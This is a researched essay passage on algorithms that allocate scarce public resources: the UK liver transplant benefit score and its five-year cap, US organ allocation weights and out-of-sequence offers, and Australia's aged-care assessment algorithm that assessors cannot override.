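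The predictions come from regression models fitted to the records of past patients. Models of this kind start from a survival curve for a reference patient and adjust it:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r

Here S₀(t) is the reference patient's chance of being alive after t days, and r is how many times greater this patient's risk is, which the model works out from the weighted facts. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year and another patient's risk is double, that patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%. Adding up the chance of being alive on each day gives the expected number of days lived. The models stop counting after five years, or 1,826 days, so

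score = sum, over days 1 to 1,826, of (chance of being alive with the transplant − chance without it).

A statistician with the weights could calculate the scores in a spreadsheet. Few other people could follow the calculation, because a patient's score changes with every donor and patients with cancer have separate models with their own weights. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call the score a form of AI because it is too complex for doctors or patients to work through in their heads. One of their readers objected that the label was misleading for ordinary regression. The objection is fair, but knowing that the method is old does not help a patient understand why she is low on the list.

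### Counting survival only up to five years

The designers stopped at five years because data for that period were readily available and data for longer periods were not. This technical choice has a large effect on who gets a liver. Attia and colleagues (2024) give the median predictions for two age groups:

| Patient's age | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
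| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,336 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 712 |

The last column subtracts one median from another, so it only approximates a typical score. Still, the older group's predicted gain is nearly twice as large. The models predict about equal survival for both groups with a transplant, because both are close to the ceiling of 1,826 days and the decades that a younger patient might live beyond it are not counted. Without a transplant, the younger group's predicted survival is much longer than the older group's, which lowers the younger group's score.

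Better surgery could not close this gap. Even if a transplant were certain to keep a younger patient alive for the full five years, a patient expected to live 861 days without it would score only 1,826 − 861 = 965. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives the scores of patients with chronic liver disease when they were offered livers that surgeons went on to transplant. The median was between 1,123 and 1,227 in every period. To compete, a younger patient has to be much more ill than is typical for that age group.

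The earlier example of two invented patients shows what a longer limit could do. The woman of 60 would live one month without the liver and five years with it, and the man of 30 would live one year without it and twenty with it. In this simplified example, these figures are certain.

| Survival counted up to | Her gain in years | His gain in years | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9 | 4 | She does |
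| 10 years | 4.9 | 9 | He does |
| 20 years | 4.9 | 19 | He does |

The order reverses once the limit passes about six years. Nothing about either patient has changed, and the predictions are perfectly accurate throughout.

In 2015, a patient group warned that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" by ignoring most of the years they stood to gain. Its comments, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, also noted that children had national priority for small livers while young adults had to compete with everyone else, and that a long wait could deprive a young adult of a career or a family. The scheme still launched with the limit in 2018, and the 2022 revision kept it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was. A 2024 paper on the score discussed the five-year limit among other limitations, but did not mention that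 it lowers the priority of younger patients.

The limit also made the score a different kind of rule. For most groups of patients, expected survival with a transplant is about four and a half years, so it barely affects the ranking. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the score mostly measures how soon each patient would die without a transplant. That makes it close to a rule that puts the sickest first, which Persad and colleagues reject. Many doctors would defend such a rule, but the working group had recommended something else, and the policy still describes the score as combining need with the benefit of the particular liver. The target variable (days lived within five years) had diverged from the aim (life gained), and the new score had lost most of the main advantage claimed for it over the old formula.

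### Cancer patients whom the model expected to live longer

The other prediction, of survival without a transplant, was also flawed. A critique by Attia and colleagues (2023) found that it was longer for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller predicted benefit, so having cancer moved a patient down the list.

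According to NHS Blood and Transplant, named offers led to 993 transplants for people with chronic liver disease and 51 for people with liver cancer in the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when the pandemic suspended it. Yet people with liver cancer made up nearly a fifth of the adults joining the list for a planned transplant.

The likely cause is that the designers fitted the two groups' models to different data sources. If the cancer patients in one source were younger, or healthier in ways the models did not account for, the models fitted to their data would predict better survival. Narayanan and colleagues compare this with a well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well in the hospital's records, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care.

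Researchers caught the asthma mistake before anyone used the model, and the case became a standard argument for models whose weights people can read. The liver models also have readable weights, but their mistake went unnoticed for years. Each set of weights looked reasonable by itself, and the mistake becomes visible only when someone tests the system as a whole by scoring the same patient with both sets and comparing the results. An agency that publishes an interpretable model makes this test possible, but someone still has to run it.

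On 4 October 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the weights and survival curves with new estimates. Patients with liver cancer received about 4% of named offers in 2021/22 and about 9% in the year after the revision, but the figure fell to 6% in the latest year.

### What patients and doctors could find out

Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. The Financial Times told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues summarise it. Her own liver doctors did not know the basics of how the score worked. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She also discovered that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal.

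Meredith learned more from an online calculator. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score's failures, built it with his team to work out the score from the facts of a case. It let her see how heavily her age counted against her. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the inscrutability of such systems is a myth, because a patient mainly wants to know how the system treats her own case. They are right about this score, but Meredith needed the calculator, which came from a researcher rather than from the body that runs the scheme.

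The official system-level explanation is more detailed than most governments provide. The policy lists every fact the models use and sets out the order of offers in flow charts. It explains that the score is the difference between expected survival with and without a transplant, but it does not mention the five-year limit. A young patient who read it carefully would probably conclude that the score favoured her, since she had the most years to gain. Narayanan and colleagues see a wider misconception here, in which people look for unfairness in the facts that go into a model when what the model predicts often matters more.

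A surgeon can refuse a match that looks wrong, but cannot move a patient up the list if their score is too low. A centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer and can accept the liver only for the patient it names. If the centre refuses, the liver goes to the next person on the list, who may be at a different hospital. Between March 2018 and September 2025, centres declined 54% of named offers and accepted another 20% without going on to use the liver for that patient. One patient received 34 offers.

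The "fast-track" route is a partial exception to ranking by predicted benefit. After seven named patients have turned down a liver because of something about the donor or the organ, every centre can bid for it at once, and the winning centre chooses its own patient. This route supplied about a quarter of planned adult transplants from brain-death donors in 2024/25. The policy also mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases its rules do not cover, but does not explain how a patient with a low score might use them.

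Committees have more power than the doctors at the bedside. The Liver Advisory Group, which is responsible for the policy, can change both the rules and the weights. In May 2023, after discussion with members of the group, NHS Blood and Transplant set to zero the weight in the non-cancer models for whether the patient was in hospital, which the data had shown to be statistically significant. The software also needs monitoring. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered the number of patients in the rankings and took eight days to remove.

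### Livers that centres still allocate themselves

NHS Blood and Transplant does not use the score when it first offers livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, known as donors after circulatory death. It offers these livers to the centre whose zone the donor was in, then to a linked centre, and then to any others willing to consider them. At each stage the doctors choose the patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, most centres pick the person in greatest need, but they also consider factors such as the patient's size, the cause of the disease and how long the liver will spend on ice. These livers carry about twice the risk of transplant failure, and the policy requires centres to explain this to patients when they join the list.

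Doctors can use livers from circulatory-death donors to help patients whom the score ranks low. In the year before the scheme began, 104 patients with liver cancer received a liver from a brain-death donor and 52 received one from a circulatory-death donor. In its first year the figures were 72 and 83, so the total barely changed, from 156 to 155. The score had moved cancer patients down the list for livers from brain-death donors, but doctors seem to have made up almost the whole difference with livers from circulatory-death donors.

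Something similar may have happened with age. These figures, calculated from the review's tables, cover planned adult transplants:

| Recipients | 2017/18 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50, brain-death livers | 220 of 635 (35%) | 123 of 415 (30%) |
| Under 50, circulatory-death livers | 38 of 186 (20%) | 97 of 310 (31%) |
| 60 or over, brain-death livers | 207 of 635 (33%) | 171 of 415 (41%) |
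| 60 or over, circulatory-death livers | 72 of 186 (39%) | 104 of 310 (34%) |

Recipients of livers allocated mainly by the score have become older, while younger patients have received a growing share of the livers that doctors allocate. The median age of adults joining the waiting list stayed between 54 and 56 over the same period. Counting both kinds of liver, people under 50 received 31% of transplants before the scheme and 30% in 2024/25. But the share of recipients under 50 who had a circulatory-death liver rose from about 15% in 2017/18 to about 44% in 2024/25. Among recipients aged 60 or over, it rose from 26% to 38%.

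The numbers vary considerably from year to year. In 2021/22, for example, people under 50 received 33% of the brain-death livers. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The figures cannot be used to test that claim, because some of the younger recipients got their livers through the fast track or the separate list for variant syndromes. Waiting times do fit the idea that doctors were helping people whose scores were too low for priority. The median wait rose from about 42 days to 134 for recipients of circulatory-death livers, and fell from 71 days to 59 for recipients of brain-death livers.

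The score now decides fewer than half of planned adult transplants. Surgeons have been using more circulatory-death livers while the supply from brain-death donors has shrunk. In the scheme's first year, 61% of planned adult transplants followed an offer to a named patient. By 2024/25 the figure was 43%, including the patients ranked by waiting time. Many patients therefore depend on the judgement of their own centre and on the number of suitable donors in its zone. This discretion softens the effects of the score but makes them harder to see in the national totals, and patients who receive a circulatory-death liver accept a greater risk that it will fail.

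### Deaths and survival since 2018

The working group wanted fewer people to die waiting. The review followed adults for a year after they joined the list for a planned transplant. The rows below do not add up to 100% because some patients left the list for other reasons, such as getting better.

| Year of joining | Transplanted | Died, or removed as too ill | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
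| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 65–71% | 10–11% | 14–19% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

In the scheme's first year, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant fell by almost half. It rose above its old level in the pandemic and has since settled a little below it, despite a fall of almost a third in transplants from brain-death donors, from 819 in 2017/18 to 564 in 2024/25. Growth in circulatory-death transplants, from 198 to 315, made up for less than half of that fall. The two-year figures are less encouraging. Before the scheme, 12–14% of patients died or became too ill within two years of joining the waiting list. The figure fell to 9% for the first two yearly groups under the scheme, but has been between 11% and 14% since.

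Survival after a transplant has not changed much since the scheme began. In the year before it, 96.2% of patients who had a planned first transplant with a liver from a brain-dead donor were alive after ninety days. In later periods the figure was between 96.5% and 98.4%. There was no statistically significant change in one-year survival for either kind of liver. If the score were good at identifying the patients who would do best with a transplant, these figures should have risen. But keeping them steady while treating older and probably more urgent patients is an achievement. The dispute is about survival in later years, and one year of follow-up is too short to measure how many years of life the scheme has gained or lost overall.

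A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the score's effect from that of other changes, because the scheme began sharing most livers nationally when it introduced the score. In 2017/18, about 74% of livers donated after brain death for planned adult transplants stayed in their own zone, but only 22% did a year later. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of urgency explain any lives saved. If so, a national list ranked by a simpler formula might have done as well.

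Mehew and colleagues studied about 6,000 donors from 2016 to 2020 to find out why livers go unused. After adjusting for differences between donors, they found that the odds of a brain-death liver going unused were 24% higher from March 2018 onwards. This rise cannot safely be attributed to the new scheme, because the odds for circulatory-death livers rose by 27% over the same period, and the rules for offering those had not changed. Something else probably contributed to both increases, each of which was only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

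Livers donated after circulatory death can serve as a comparison for only some purposes. If doctors use them to compensate patients who lose out under the score, the score affects who receives them, even though it does not rank patients for them. A fair test would have needed some regions to join the scheme later than others.

### The defence of the score

The scheme's defenders answered the critique of its cancer predictions in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues replied that young people with liver cancer have more stable livers than other patients and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also emphasised that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. In a separate letter, Qu and Schmelzle warned that MELD, a severity score used in many countries and favoured by the critics, also has problems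 with cancer patients.

The risk of recurrence is a good reason not to rush some cancer patients to surgery. The argument from stable livers is weaker, because the critics compared patients who were identical apart from the cancer, and the models already include blood tests of liver function. Recurrence after surgery also should not affect the prediction they objected to, which was of survival without a transplant. Deaths did fall in the early years, and Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence of an overall benefit, but a system can save lives in total while treating one group badly.

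There are better reasons for the five-year limit than the convenience of the data. Predicting survival over twenty years would require data from patients who had their operations more than twenty years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. A longer limit would also make age count for much more, and a 62-year-old with a month to live might reasonably ask why the possible old age of a 30-year-old should outweigh the next five years of her own life. These serious arguments would have carried more weight if the designers had made them publicly in 2015, when the patient group raised the problem.

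Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the effect on younger patients. The service could collect data over longer periods. It could require the ages of recipients to match a distribution that the public considers fair, and let the model maximise benefit within that constraint. Or it could remove age from the list of facts, which would be the easiest option to explain but is the one they like least. Removing age would leave the five-year limit in place, so the models would still not count benefit in later decades, and their predictions would be less accurate. The second option makes the trade-off between people most explicit, since a committee would have to state how many livers each age group should get.

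Many people would also want to consider things that the score leaves out. Trivedi told the Financial Times that patients thought the treatment of the young especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, whereas drinking causes many of the later cases. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British adults which predictions should affect who gets a liver. About 77% would count a prediction that the patient will drink less, and 21% a prediction that the patient will contribute more to society. They also point out that the models' predictions may already reflect behaviour. Hepatitis C, one of the listed facts for cancer patients, can indicate injecting drug use as well as a biological risk, which makes it harder to separate medical predictions from predictions of conduct, as Cutts does.

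The ninety-month review lists no changes to the score after those of October 2022 and May 2023. The policy that took effect in October 2025 changed the rules on splitting livers between two patients and on how many livers a centre may accept at once. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way the scheme ranks planned patients. The highest score of any planned adult recipient since 2018 is 1,649 days, which is consistent with the models counting no more than 1,826 days.

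## Organ allocation in the United States: public weights and human exceptions

American officials also rank transplant patients by formula, but much of the debate about the formula's aims happens in public before it takes effect. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a national body whose committees include surgeons and patients, writes the rules for each organ. It usually publishes proposals, invites comments and commissions simulations before its board votes. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. For each donor, software ranks the suitable patients. One of 55 regional organ procurement organisations then offers the organ to them in that order, and each patient's hospital accepts or declines.

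### Ten years of argument about kidneys

David Robinson, who studies technology policy, tells the history of the 2014 kidney rules in his book *Voices in the Code*. In a Tech Policy Press piece of the same title, the host of a panel on the book praised the process it describes for being inclusive and accountable. Under the earlier rules, a patient's place depended mainly on waiting time and tissue match. A kidney that could have worked for thirty years might go to someone likely to live for ten, while a young patient might receive one that soon failed and have to rejoin the list.

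At hearings covered by American Medical News (2005), some speakers said that putting the sickest first would penalise people who had kept their blood pressure down. Choosing the best genetic match made kidneys work 15–25% better and longer, but it also made some patients wait longer because of their genes. The only policy everyone seemed to agree on was priority for children. Urgency matters less for kidneys than for livers because, as the ethicist Robert Veatch explained on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2011), dialysis can keep people alive for years, though they generally do less well than people with transplants.

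In 2007 the kidney committee presented a formula called life years from transplant. Like the British liver score, it ranked patients by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one, but it had no five-year limit and so favoured the young. Simulations suggested that it would greatly increase total years of life and shift many kidneys away from older people. Critics objected that a healthy person of 60 who had waited for years would keep losing to younger newcomers, and that doctors could not explain the calculation to their patients.

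In 2011 the committee proposed a simpler system. The best fifth of kidneys would go to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, and the rest would go to patients within fifteen years of the donor's age. Matching by age raised problems under federal law against age discrimination, so the committee dropped it. The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept the proposal for the best fifth of kidneys and allocated the others mainly by waiting time. They counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients whose doctors had referred them late. They also gave extra priority to patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. The formula for expected survival uses only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Age still counts against older patients, mainly in allocating the best fifth of kidneys.

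Robinson credits public input and transparency for the overhaul, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). But Gentry, who studies organ allocation, points out that the debate took ten years even though its participants had decided not to address geographic differences. Transparency also did not expose every fault. Laboratories used a formula that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which could delay when these patients' waiting time began to count. OPTN did not ban the formula until 2022.

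### Asking people for weights

For lungs, OPTN asked people to put numbers on their values. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the old rules, under which software sorted patients into 36 classes by features such as distance and blood type before comparing how ill they were. A very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much healthier one at 249 miles. When researchers worked out what weights these rules implied, distance had a weight of 81%, which probably nobody had ever proposed. That figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away. Over realistic distances it would be far lower, but distance still mattered more than anything else.

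*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people then compared the aims in pairs. They chose which aim in each pair mattered more and rated the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). For example, if someone rated urgency three times as important as distance, the weights for those two aims alone would be 75% and 25%. Software combined the answers into a full set of weights. The table shows these weights alongside those OPTN adopted, with some figures rounded.

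| What counts | Implied by old rules (adult donors) | Public exercise | Adopted in 2021 | In force since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age group | 4%, favouring adults | 22%, favouring under-18s | 20%, favouring under-18s | 18.9%, favouring under-18s |
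| Blood type, antibodies and height that make matching hard | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having once donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The figures from the exercise give equal weight to six groups of participants, whose priorities differed. Staff of procurement organisations put past donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. When asked to divide 100% between urgency and later survival, members of the general public gave urgency 36%, almost reversing the existing two-to-one ratio in favour of urgency. One participant rejected the question and preferred the British approach of ranking patients by the survival they would gain.

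The exercise is weak evidence of public opinion. Hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%, and participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Alcorn warned the lung committee not to treat it as an opinion survey, and the committee departed from its results. For instance, it cut the weight for past donors because they rarely need lungs.

The committee also tested possible weights in simulations. Weighting urgency and later survival equally reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival reduced them to 231, but slightly more recipients died within two years of their transplants. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival. Anyone who thinks that preventing deaths on the list matters more can see that this choice led to 29 more simulated deaths there.

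### How the lung score ranks two patients

Since March 2023, each lung patient has had a score out of 100 for each donor. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives every formula. Each characteristic receives a rating from 0 to 100%, and the software multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. The survival predictions come from statistical models whose weights OPTN publishes, and people chose the rest of the formula.

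The rating for later survival is the predicted number of days divided by 1,826, or five years. The previous lung score had counted only one year, which some participants in the exercise considered too short. The rating for urgency follows a curve:

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days, out of the next 365, that the patient can expect to live without a transplant. Someone with 200 days gets 14%, someone with 100 gets 39% and someone with 10 gets 91%. The committee chose a curve because a day's delay uses up a quarter of the remaining time for a patient with four days left, but only 1% for a patient with 100.

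Because the formula is public, anyone can work out how it weighs one patient's claim against another's. The committee asked how much more urgent an adult's case would have to be to outrank a child's. Suppose the child is a teenager who the model predicts will survive the whole year, and the two patients are otherwise alike. Being under 18 is worth 80% as much as the maximum for urgency, so the adult ranks first only if his expected survival is about 24 days or less. The committee also chose transparency over precision when it measured distance in a straight line, because better estimates of travel cost would have needed live or proprietary data.

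A small change in the weights can reverse a ranking. In the example below, two adults need the same lungs and differ only in urgency and distance. Ann can expect to live 100 days, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor. Ben can expect to live 200 days, and his hospital is 40 miles away.

| | Urgency rating | Distance rating | Points with distance at 10% | Points with distance at 15% |
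|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 39.0% | 45.0% | 9.74 + 4.50 = 14.24 | 9.20 + 6.75 = 15.95 |
| Ben | 13.7% | 98.4% | 3.42 + 9.84 = 13.26 | 3.23 + 14.76 = 17.99 |

Ann ranks first under the 2021 weights and Ben under the 2026 weights. The order reverses when the weight on distance passes about 11.6%. OPTN also replaced the distance scales in 2026, but the example uses the new scale throughout to isolate the effect of the weights.

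### A mistake in the blood-type points

Lungs from a type O donor suit patients of any blood type, but type O patients can use only type O lungs. The simulations predicted that the new score would raise the transplant rate for type O patients. But in the score's first three months, they received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the previous three months, while transplants increased for every other blood type. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain that the simulation wrongly allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of every blood type.

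The public exercise could not have caught this problem, because it was in the scale rather than the weight. Blood type had a weight of 5%, worth up to five points out of 100, but the original scale gave type O patients only 0.455 points and type A patients 0.0455, a difference of less than half a point. OPTN found the error in July 2023 and introduced a new scale on 27 September that gave type O patients all five points and type A patients 0.3. OPTN made the correction less than seven months after the score's launch, whereas the British service took over four years to correct its cancer predictions.

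Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% after the correction, though it was still only about half the rate for type A. They estimated that if OPTN had used the corrected scale from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, most of which would otherwise have gone to type A patients. About 4.6 fewer type O patients and 4.1 more type A patients would have died waiting, so total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105. The case for the correction therefore depends on fairness between blood types, not on the number of lives saved.

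The overall results look good. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the year before the new score with the year after it. For every 100 patient-years on the waiting list, transplants rose from 281 to 327, and deaths and removals for being too ill fell from 24 to 17. According to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, survival six months after a transplant did not change. As in Britain, other changes may explain part of the improvement. Access for type O patients remained a concern, and in October 2025 the lung committee was again looking for ways to improve it (OPTN, 2025).

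### Exceptions that other doctors approve

American liver patients can get a higher score when the standard one, MELD, understates their need. MELD relies mainly on blood tests, which can look reassuring in someone whose liver cancer is growing. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes how the patient's hospital can request the increase from the board. Liver doctors and surgeons from a nationwide pool decide each request using written policy and guidance. An adult who gets an exception usually receives a score a few points below the median for recent transplants near the donor's hospital. HRSA updates that median twice a year.

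The guidance changes as treatments change. OPTN recently proposed a way for cancer patients who have had immunotherapy to get an exception. It also proposed to make clear that people whose cancer returns after surgery do not have to wait six months for a full exception score.

A similar board handles lungs, with nine of its twelve reviewers considering each request. A hospital can seek extra points for anything except distance. Exceptions do not always help enough. OPTN (2025) summarises the lung committee's discussion of the score's first two years, in which members noted that patients with one group of diagnoses were more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant even after the board had approved an exception. The score may be missing part of what makes these patients' cases urgent. If so, changing the model would help more than further exceptions.

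Both boards let people change a formula's result, within limits. A hospital must make a case for its patient, the reviewers follow published guidance, and their decision changes the patient's score rather than assigning a particular organ.

### Organs offered out of sequence

Procurement organisations have also departed from the list without asking any board, a practice OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* that it is meant to place an organ quickly in exceptional cases. But Wilkerson (2025), a liver recipient and secretary of OPTN's board, reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that it rose from about 1% of allocations in 2019 to about 18% in 2024.

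The practice became a scandal in early 2025 with a New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) also published. Reporters found that procurement organisations used shortcuts to steer organs to selected hospitals, and that some hospitals kept "hot lists" of preferred patients. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after being skipped near the top of a list. Some of them might have been too sick for the organ, so the practice may not have caused every death. Patients rarely learned where they stood or whether they had been skipped, so they had no decision to appeal.

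The best defence of the practice is that it saves organs from going to waste. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody finds a recipient in time. If hospitals have declined a kidney for hundreds of patients, it makes sense to send it to a hospital that will take it.

*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) discusses a study of 15,602 kidneys from donors who had at least one kidney allocated out of sequence. Over the period studied, the median place on the waiting list at which procurement organisations stopped following it fell from 393rd to 28th. After so few offers, an organisation can seldom know that a kidney would otherwise go to waste. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing the Times, attributes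 the rise in out-of-sequence allocation partly to favouritism and convenience.

In February 2025, the federal health department ordered OPTN to produce a plan for bringing its members into compliance. In July, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on composite scores like the one for lungs until the reforms had advanced. The pause also delayed the kidney committee, which had run its own weighting exercise with 431 participants (OPTN, 2022). In August, the government launched a public dashboard showing how often each organisation departs from the list. The rate for June was 15.2%.

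### The emergency change to the lung weights

In October 2025 HRSA linked the rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation to the score introduced in 2023, and OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes. Under that score, offers went to hospitals across a wider area, which made placing lungs more complicated. The committee had about a month to respond. By then, out-of-sequence allocation had fallen almost to its level before the new score, and the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the weights. Its members agreed, with three abstentions, that if the board had to act, it should raise the weight on distance to 15% and adopt a new distance scale. On 20 November the board made both changes as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025).

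The evidence for blaming the score was weak. Kidneys had no composite score, yet out-of-sequence allocation of kidneys had risen nearly tenfold since 2021, as Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*. Still, a ranking cannot protect patients if procurement organisations ignore it. The committee's new modelling showed that a 15% weight with the revised scale would shorten journeys and avoid most of the harm to children and type O patients, though short patients would remain at risk. Weights above 15% increased deaths on the waiting list. The 2021 simulations had predicted 269 deaths at 15% and 260 at 10%, but they used a different distance scale and contained the blood-type error.

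Patients and doctors objected as much to the process as to the weights. OPTN had spent more than two years consulting on the original weights, but sought no public comment before changing them. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), writing with other patient groups, asked why the board had overridden its expert committee. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two doctors who run a Florida lung programme warned that older patients with scarred lungs would lose offers from distant donors, and pointed out that hospitals can already filter out offers from too far away. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, noted that nobody had modelled how type O patients would fare under the combination of the original score, its correction and the new cut in their points. Sinha suggested that if distance had to keep its 15%, the extra points should come only from the priority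 for children.

The new weights took effect in May 2026. Public comment closed on 3 July, and the emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it. A public body can change an open formula quickly and without consulting anyone first, but critics of this change could at least see exactly which patients would lose points.

Wider reform is only partly complete. At an April 2026 board meeting summarised in OPTN (2026), Wilkerson said that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025, probably because of closer oversight. His group had agreed on a definition of an organ offer, and procurement organisations would have to document each offer electronically. Until then, OPTN had consistently tracked only transplanted organs. The group had also drawn up criteria for kidneys that need a faster route, so that hurrying a fragile organ would no longer look like skipping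 people. Parts of the programme were on hold, some awaiting new software. In June, HRSA was still developing a version of the dashboard that would show each organ separately, according to OPTN (2026).

Patients struggle to find out why an organ went to someone else, even when the ranking formula is public. Neergaard describes the case of Katherine Screws, who lost her small intestine in a car crash. Her hospital in Arizona predicted a transplant within about six months, but she waited three years. At an unusual meeting with a procurement organisation, she learned that hospitals differ in which organs they accept. She then moved to a hospital across the country and had a transplant within weeks. One large study found a sixteen-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients get a kidney transplant. A new public database lets patients compare hospitals' waiting times, but Screws also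 wanted to know when a possible organ came up for her and why it was not a match.

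## Home care for older Australians: assessors lose the power to override

For most of the past year, older Australians who applied for help at home could not look up the full formula used to assess them, whereas Americans waiting for a lung transplant can look up every weight in the formula that ranks them. The assessors who interviewed the Australian applicants could not look up the full formula either, and they could not change its result.

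Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act, pays for services such as housework, personal care and nursing to help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor completes a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, with the older person, which can take up to three hours if their needs are complex. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign the person a funding level from 1 to 8, place them in a separate home support programme, or find them ineligible. The yearly budget at launch ran from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a page by the care provider Trilogy Care.

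A second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how soon the money arrives. People in the urgent category always get their full funding. Others may first get interim funding of 60% of the approved amount, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). Someone at level 5, with a budget of $39,697, would get about $23,800 in interim funding, little more than the full budget for level 3.

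The department's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists funding levels for ongoing home support among the decisions that software makes, and its automation arrangements also cover priority. A person called an assessment delegate still has to approve the outcome. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 at which the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point was of a delegate who could not change anything. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers gave an accurate picture of the person. A delegate can ask for a mistaken answer to be corrected, but cannot change the funding level because they believe it is too low for the person's needs.

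### Written rules with a statistical layer

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool's algorithm "rules-based", which describes its structure well, although part of it came from data. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information, describes three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second how well their current help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complicated than that of someone with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are public, set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third.

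As with the British liver score, anyone who had the weights could do the sums in a spreadsheet. The department says it built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a three-month national trial that began in April 2023. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used the answers to an assessment to score how much support a person would need. If the department fitted its equations to those scores, the algorithm predicts experts' opinions of what people need and does not take into account what later happened to them. According to the same article, no studies have examined how well the tool's assessments predict the services people use or how they fare.

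Secrecy and lack of technical knowledge, two of the three sources of opacity that Burrell distinguishes, were enough to make the tool opaque. It did not involve the third, machine learning that even its developers cannot follow. On 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, because the model was simple enough to follow but the people who used it or were affected by its results did not have the equations. An assessor could read the first two layers in the Rules and still be unable to tell a client which answer had kept her at level 3.

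The software also uses less information than the assessor collects. Assessors can type notes into free-text fields, and Atkinson told the senators that these notes help them write a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. Details the fixed questions miss can therefore affect the advice a person gets about services, but not the funding she gets for them.

### How the override disappeared

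Early versions of the tool had an override. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson said assessors could override the result during that trial. Assessors told the department, during both this trial and the later national one, that they valued the free-text fields.

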